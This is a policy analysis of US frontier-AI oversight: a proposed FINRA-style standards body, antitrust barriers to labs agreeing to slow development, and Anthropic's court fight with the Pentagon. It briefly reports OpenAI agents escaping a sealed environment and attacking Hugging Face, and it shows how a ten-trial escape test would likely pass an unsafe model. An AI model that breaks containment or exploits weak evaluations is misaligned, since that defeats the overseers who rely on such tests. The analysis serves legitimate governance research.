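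Bessent had also begun to sound warier of the labs. In September he told a House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He didn't reject a new regulator, and the Super Intelligence Force could still revive the idea, since its report will cover standards for advanced models.

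Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), in late 2026 or early 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had at first wanted federal oversight. Without that oversight, SAFA would have no supervisor to reject a weak rule and no legal power over companies that did not join, so it would resemble FINRA mainly in being funded by its industry.

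SAFA might still be useful. It would define what the labs' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, set guidelines for reporting incidents, and decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs, a question the Accord leaves open. Some people in the working group also want SAFA to test models because they think CAISI lacks the resources. They are probably right about that, but a larger budget for CAISI would solve the problem without putting the companies' own body in charge of the tests. Labs and officials also seem to trust few of the same people. The shortlist for SAFA's chair reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, whom the Super Intelligence Force's charter lists as an outside participant.

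### Thomas's design for a supervised body

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, before Google did. His July article for Lawfare fills in many details that the other plans leave out.

**Membership.** Any organization that maintains a model trained with 10^26 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) would have to join. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. By this rule, a model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Because the amount of training doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, Thomas wants a test of capabilities to replace the threshold eventually. The supervising agency would make that change,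 because the members would have an interest in where the threshold was set. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no votes.

Thomas considers several agencies as the supervisor and finds something wrong with each. The SEC knows how to oversee industry-funded bodies but can't judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff, keep it in the Commerce Department and separate it from NIST, which isn't a regulator.

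The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Members would elect the industry governors, so that no company would have an automatic seat once the body was large enough. A new governor would need majority support from each group of governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years. Only the board could remove a governor.

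The supervisor would have to approve every rule the body wrote. It could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body failed to respond adequately. Thomas thinks that threat should usually be enough to get an adequate response, because companies would rather write a rule themselves than have the supervisor write it.

**Enforcement.** The auditors who inspect companies would be separate from the staff who design tests. The auditors would look at training data, training methods and monitoring after release. The tests would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Most disputes would end in a settlement. A company could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines and orders to withdraw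 a model.

**Money.** Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so users of foreign and open-weight models on American computers would contribute too. No lab could threaten to withhold its dues. Thomas doesn't suggest a rate, but a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million from every $100 billion spent on computing. That is at least five times CAISI's 2025 budget and enough for 100 engineers at the $1 million a year Thomas thinks each would cost. The levy wouldn't fully separate the body from the companies it regulates, though, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

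### What would happen to a weak test

Suppose Congress passes a law like this, and the body has to write a test of whether AI agents can break out of a sealed environment, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face. In the body's draft, the developer runs ten trials, and the model passes if it never gets out.

If a model would escape in one trial out of 20, and the trials are independent, the chance that it stays inside in all ten trials is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so this unsafe model would probably pass. With 100 trials, the chance would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Whether the test is useful therefore depends on the number of trials.

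The committees that draft rules could choose ten trials rather than 100 without any corrupt motive. In Thomas's design, engineers on loan from the member companies would sit on these committees. They know how much time and money a long trial takes, and their employers want to release models quickly. The body's own staff could argue for 100 trials. So could Thomas's proposed committee of company safety officers, which would have direct access to the board, but the companies would employ those officers too.

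The draft then goes to the board, where the independent governors can defeat it if they vote together. But if every governor votes and a simple majority decides, industry governors who vote as a bloc need only two independent votes to pass it. This holds for any board on which independents outnumber industry governors by two or three. With ten industry and 12 independent governors, for example, a majority is 12. A majority of the industry governors can also block any candidate for an independent seat. Thomas wants this rule so that companies respect the independent governors, but it could also keep out the people most likely to ask why there are only ten trials.

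If the board approves the draft, the supervisor can still stop it. If the supervisor published the draft for comment, as the SEC does, outside scientists could point out the arithmetic. The supervisor could send the rule back with a deadline and, if the second draft was no better, require 100 trials itself. It would have to give reasons and stay within the subjects listed in the law. This is probably the best place to stop capture, and a better one than FERC had with NERC. But it depends on an agency with enough specialists to see the problem and a president who wants it fixed, and a president worried about losing ground to China might prefer ten trials.

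A court would be more likely to stop a strict rule than a weak one. A lab that had to run 100 trials could show what they cost and argue that the supervisor had not justified them. If the supervisor had approved a rule requiring only ten, a member of the public would generally have to show a concrete injury to sue, and a higher risk of a future disaster may not count. Congress could reduce this imbalance by letting certain outside groups challenge a rule as too weak, though courts might not accept all such challenges.

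Once the ten-trial rule was in force, even excellent auditors could only check whether the developer had run ten trials honestly. Separating auditors from the people who design tests protects the audit without improving the tests themselves.

### FINRA's record

Critics of the idea often point to FINRA. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the brokerages that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

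FINRA's more recent record is also unflattering. The Daily Upside cites an analysis that found 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, while actions against small firms rose 27% to 103. It also cites a study that found about 30% of the brokers FINRA had sanctioned were still working in the industry.

Defenders could fairly answer that none of this compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job. Fewer cases might mean that firms behaved better, and the SEC has missed plenty of fraud too. Thomas's plan also partly addresses Bennett's complaint, since a lab can't treat withdrawing its best model as a routine cost. Still, a regulator that fails to label 13 bad brokerages does limited damage, and a similar lapse with a model that can design pathogens could be far worse.

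The history of FINRA's board raises more doubt about this design. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had not properly enforced its rules on the Nasdaq stock market, and that Nasdaq dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC ordered substantial independent representation on the board. It did correct a case of capture, but only after investors had traded in a badly policed market.

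In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that giving up Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest, and that its professional staff, its audit committee and the SEC still protect its independence. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but brokers would still have more votes than the public on the board that regulates them. Thomas had used FINRA's public majority as his example four months earlier. Congress could make such a change harder for an AI body by writing a public majority into the law.

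Member firms also seem to be getting their way on enforcement. In June 2026 two outside experts gave FINRA 24 recommendations, including narrower requests for information and time limits on some investigations. The recommendations would address many of the firms' longstanding complaints, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. Some of the proposed changes are basic fairness, but they show how steadily a regulated industry can press its case when few members of the public are paying attention.

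### Money, secrets and unreliable tests

Two former officials and a colleague raise different problems in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could work, but they compare industry funding to the credit rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which the company that issued a bond paid the agency that rated it. They also worry about "composition drift", in which public representatives develop conflicts of interest over time. For example, an independent governor might hope to join a lab's board later.

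The credit-rating comparison is only partly right. An issuer could take its business to a friendlier agency, but a lab couldn't choose a different regulator if membership in a single body were compulsory. The comparison fits the Accord's auditors better. Still, a compulsory body could become reluctant to upset the industry that funds it.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep AI companies' money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Industry could pay for shared testing tools, while research institutions and civil liberties groups, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would carry out the evaluations. This would create fewer conflicts of interest than Thomas's levy, but the evaluators would need funding from outside the industry. Congress has given CAISI very little money, and foundations can change their priorities.

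Secrecy is another problem that FINRA never faced. A body that could test every lab's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and its findings might help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues want fixed levels of disclosure from the start, with public ratings, confidential findings for the lab and classified details for officials. Without these levels, they expect officials to classify more and more. They would also tie funding and access together in multi-year agreements, because an evaluator can't find much if a lab decides each time what to show.

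The tests aren't very reliable yet either. Benchmarks become too easy, and a model may change after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and would describe early results as provisional. This gives some support to Google's plan to start by auditing procedures, though Google would let each lab write its own. It also suggests that Hassabis's final stage, in which a model must pass a test to go on sale, could take longer to reach than he hopes.

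Even a very good body would address only some of people's concerns about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes Google for helping to define which AI problems count, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that people will trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Google would leave those issues to other laws, which is reasonable only if those laws are adequate. Kahn adds that rules for the American market wouldn't apply to a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

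### Why not an ordinary agency?

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, argues that self-regulatory organizations can be part of AI regulation but can't replace public oversight. Some lab leaders also want a larger role for government. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* contrasts Hassabis's plan with Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, and with Altman's proposal for a US-led international forum.

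Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator every advantage of a self-regulatory one. It could let the regulator pay high salaries, collect fees from industry, write rules quickly and put company experts on its technical committees. But he says Congress doesn't do this. It has never let civil servants earn $1 million, and when it wants a fast and expert regulator, it sets up a body like FINRA or NERC.

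This is true of the whole package but less true of its parts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, is funded by fees from the banks it supervises and pays its staff outside the normal civil service scale. Thomas's plan also needs Congress to pass an ambitious law that makes membership compulsory, creates a new supervising agency and imposes a levy on some of the richest companies in the world. A Congress willing to do that might also pay government engineers properly. The salary gap is still an obstacle, since even well-paid bank examiners earn far less than $1 million.

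Private bodies don't always run things better than government does. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the trade-tracking system that FINRA and the stock exchanges run together. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, 29 self-regulatory organizations own the system, the SEC found this arrangement hard to manage, and the annual cost had grown to nearly $250 million. The SEC would pay for it with money from Congress, a funding source that Thomas considers too unstable for AI.

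Thomas also argues that a private board would be harder for a president to control. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the governors of a private nonprofit. That could protect the body's staff and test results from a sudden change of policy. It would protect the rules less, because each would still need approval from an agency whose head the president could fire.

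## May rival companies agree to slow down?

A standards body could keep a dangerous model off the market, but labs could still build more capable models as fast as they liked. In September 2026 the heads of several leading labs said that the pace of development was itself a danger. Any of them could slow down alone, but they would rather do it together, which American antitrust law may forbid because it protects competition.

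### Why a worried lab may keep racing

Martin compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how this can happen.

Two companies, Alder and Birch, share a market worth $100 billion in profit. If they work at the same speed, each gets half. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all the profit. That chance is 10% if both slow, 25% if one races and 30% if both race. The table shows each company's expected profit, which is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster.

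| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | Alder $45 billion, Birch $45 billion | Alder $15 billion, Birch $60 billion |
| **Alder races** | Alder $60 billion, Birch $15 billion | Alder $35 billion, Birch $35 billion |

Alder earns more by racing whether Birch slows ($60 billion against $45 billion) or races ($35 billion against $15 billion). Birch faces the same choice, so both race and expect $35 billion each, although each would get $45 billion if both slowed.

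A fine of more than $20 billion for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the other company did. A smaller prize would also help. If a lone racer won only $55 billion of the market, it would expect about $41 billion, less than if both slowed. But if Birch raced, Alder would do slightly better by racing too, so each company would need to be confident that the other was slowing.

Greater danger has a similar effect. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% with one racer and 60% with two. Alder would now slow if it knew Birch was slowing, because racing alone would bring only $40 billion. If Birch raced, though, Alder would race too, because it would expect $20 billion from racing and $10 billion from slowing. A company can therefore race even if it greatly fears disaster. Anthropic has described its position in roughly these terms. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully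 Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Quick detection makes cheating less attractive. If the figures in the table were quarterly profits, a company that secretly raced would gain $15 billion a quarter until its rival found out. Both would then race, and the cheater would earn $10 billion a quarter less than if both had slowed down. A cheater caught after one quarter would be worse off two quarters later. One that hid for a year would lose its gains over the next six quarters.

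The example considers only the two companies. A third company could race while they slowed. A disaster would also hurt people who own no shares in either company, so the companies might accept more risk than the public would. And customers would wait longer for better products, which is the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent.

AI labs sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first big stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition probably limits how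 long a lab will slow down alone to weeks or months. No lab paused when the 2023 open letter asked them all to stop for six months.

### The calls for restraint

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first and soon more than 1,200, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow development if that becomes necessary.

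Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown had become necessary, both because AI development had sped up since about the summer as AI increasingly helped to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can teach them much more, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

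Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether the lab follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress.
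3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Evaluators could provide the detection that the Alder and Birch example requires. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the access labs had given so far but found that evaluators still had less than employees, partly because labs want to protect their intellectual property. A company racing in secret would presumably want to hide the same kind of information.

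Holland & Knight list several possible limits: caps on computing power, restrictions on training runs and restrictions on using AI to improve AI. Labs could also agree on checkpoints. If a model broke into software at a certain success rate, it would have to pass alignment tests before its developer continued.

Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development. He said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from release. Withholding releases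 while research continues would be bad for the public, because customers would lose access to better models while the labs could still use them to build more powerful ones.

### Why an agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. These include price fixing and agreements to restrict output, such as two steelmakers promising to make less steel.

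A promise by two labs to delay their next models looks much like the steelmakers' promise. Even under the rule of reason, the labs might fail to defend it as a safety measure. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products. But a lab's lawyers would have to weigh that hope against the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

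The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was fixed. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. A contract to pause is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one lab's failure would still delay another lab's product. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

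Joint work on safety is much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that sharing model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques can resemble that kind of sharing, but that talks about release dates or training budgets carry more antitrust risk. The Accord's signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly, could therefore discuss ways of containing agents with less legal risk than launch plans.

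A rule that every model must pass a certain test before release is a safety standard, but it can also delay a rival. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set the threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Such a rule is probably easier to defend if each company can pass the test independently and one company's failure does not stop the others from releasing their models.

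### Possible legal protection

Amodei asked the government to mediate between labs or issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies at some point asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Altman and the companies may both be right about the law, because talking about safety carries very different legal risks from agreeing to slow down.

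The easiest step would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they began asking for advice on new ones. Guidance shows companies what the agencies are likely to challenge. It can also influence judges, but it doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

A lab that wants a more specific answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department views a particular plan. A letter would not prevent private lawsuits. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

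Congress could give stronger protection, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers two laws it could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that are clearly linked to a danger, limited in time and subject to review. The 2015 cybersecurity law already exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Congress could extend that exemption to information about dangers from frontier models, which would protect labs that warn each other but not labs that agree to slow down.

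Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The act has lapsed, but its section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date and remains in force. Using it would be faster than passing a new law, but it would also let the president and a few companies set terms that affect all their competitors, with little involvement from Congress.

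Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks real safety work doesn't need one because the law already allows it. He is probably right about most safety work, but his answer doesn't help labs that want to agree on a slower pace.

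*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported a survey that asked experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies could lawfully trade less competition for more safety. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber published the comments unsigned and gave no count, so the survey is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

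### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. They filed in federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

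The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed the same day. They also cite the July letter, which mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

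The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. An executive who writes "Dario is right" has not clearly promised anything, and the public replies set no common limit or date. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, and OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said that the company worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Private messages from that period could help either side. The plaintiffs would also have to show harm. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18, which doesn't look like a slowdown, though nobody outside the company knows what it would have released otherwise.

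The case is still at an early stage, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet on whether the labs broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and use arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the case. Even a weak case may make lawyers more cautious about talks between labs, including useful ones.

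### Safety measure or cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to protect their profits. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would create one, because established companies can afford heavy regulation that new ones can't. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

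These critics have a reasonable case. A slowdown would let the leading labs spend less on training while customers kept paying, and Gomez competes with these labs, so he knows how much a barrier to entry would hurt. The labs' lobbying also doesn't always match their warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* cites Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

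Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, according to Fortune (2026). He notes that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue. Anthropic's delay is also some evidence of sincerity, because the company risked part of its lead without a promise from anyone else. But the terms of an agreement matter more than the motives behind it, because sincere people can still make an agreement that harms their competitors.

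A challenger that is 12 months behind the leaders and would normally progress at the same speed will never catch up if a pact makes every company work at half speed. If the pact halves only the leaders' speed, the challenger will draw level after two years. That is better for competition but could be worse for safety, since a less careful company might take the lead. A compromise would be to limit every company whose models reach a dangerous level of capability, leaving challengers free to catch up to that point. As with the membership threshold in Thomas's plan, somebody other than the leaders should set the level.

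Other terms would make a pact look less like a cartel. The pact could address a specific danger, expire unless an outside body renewed it, and leave prices and ordinary products alone. The companies could publish the terms, and evaluators they couldn't dismiss could check them. Felstead wants conditions like these rather than a general exemption for AI labs.

By the end of November, Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the limit could be a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models.

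A law like this would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. It would also bind labs that had refused to join a pact. Antitrust law generally allows the labs to lobby for it together, even if it would hurt their challengers, so Congress would have to check the law for the harm to competition that a court would look for in a private agreement.

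## What happens when the government and a company disagree?

Testing agreements, pledges and standards bodies work best when officials and companies want roughly the same thing. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a contract, and the government responded with powers that Congress had created mainly to keep out saboteurs. The two sides are still in court. That summer the Commerce Department used another power to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and the White House pressured OpenAI over its GPT-5.6 model.

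### The terms in dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). By 2025 national security users had their own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

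That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. He also argued that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out.

The Pentagon held that the government, not its suppliers, decides how to fight. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave a more practical reason on CNBC in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that many of the department's suppliers make weapons and can't rely on software whose terms forbid weapons development. He described the terms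 more broadly than Judge Lin, who found only two restrictions still in dispute.

Both positions are reasonable. A military that buys from many companies would rather not keep track of a different list of forbidden uses for each one. A company can also decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks is unsafe. The buyer then usually goes elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

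### From ultimatum to blacklist

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any agency. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

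Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this rule would have stopped Amazon and Google from selling Anthropic computing power.

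Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterward, on March 3, under two different laws. He relied on a four-page memo, dated the day before, in which Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

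### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to employees that leaked the following week, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and accused Sam Altman of lying. In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman (2026) asks how much cooperation on safety anyone can expect from companies whose leaders get along so badly.

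OpenAI said in July that its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As described, these limits resemble Anthropic's. Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused from Anthropic, or the wording of OpenAI's contracts gives officials more room to decide what counts as surveillance or an autonomous weapon. Publishing the relevant clauses would show which is true without revealing any operation.

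### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The older law, Section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Lawfare knew of no American company that the government had designated under either law.

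Judge Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to order military contractors to boycott the company. Just Security had similarly argued that this power is "not a sanctions authority". Judge Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and that they had given it no chance to reply beforehand. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology.

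The misunderstanding was about what Anthropic can do after it delivers a model. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model, or shut it down. An update requires a whole new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. By the summer the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, and argued instead that the company might secretly train its own moral judgments into a future version.

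The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, found this worry reasonable. In April it had refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 in its decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

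FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. In his view, the Pentagon had reason to worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The majority found that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision had given the company enough due process.

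Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor has to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. This is the better objection to the ruling. By the majority's reasoning, a company that sold the army a drone programmed not to fly near airports would also be "manipulating" its product, even if it disclosed the limit. The majority is right that tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. But this is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded to Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

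On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse expected the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch, which is a small sample.

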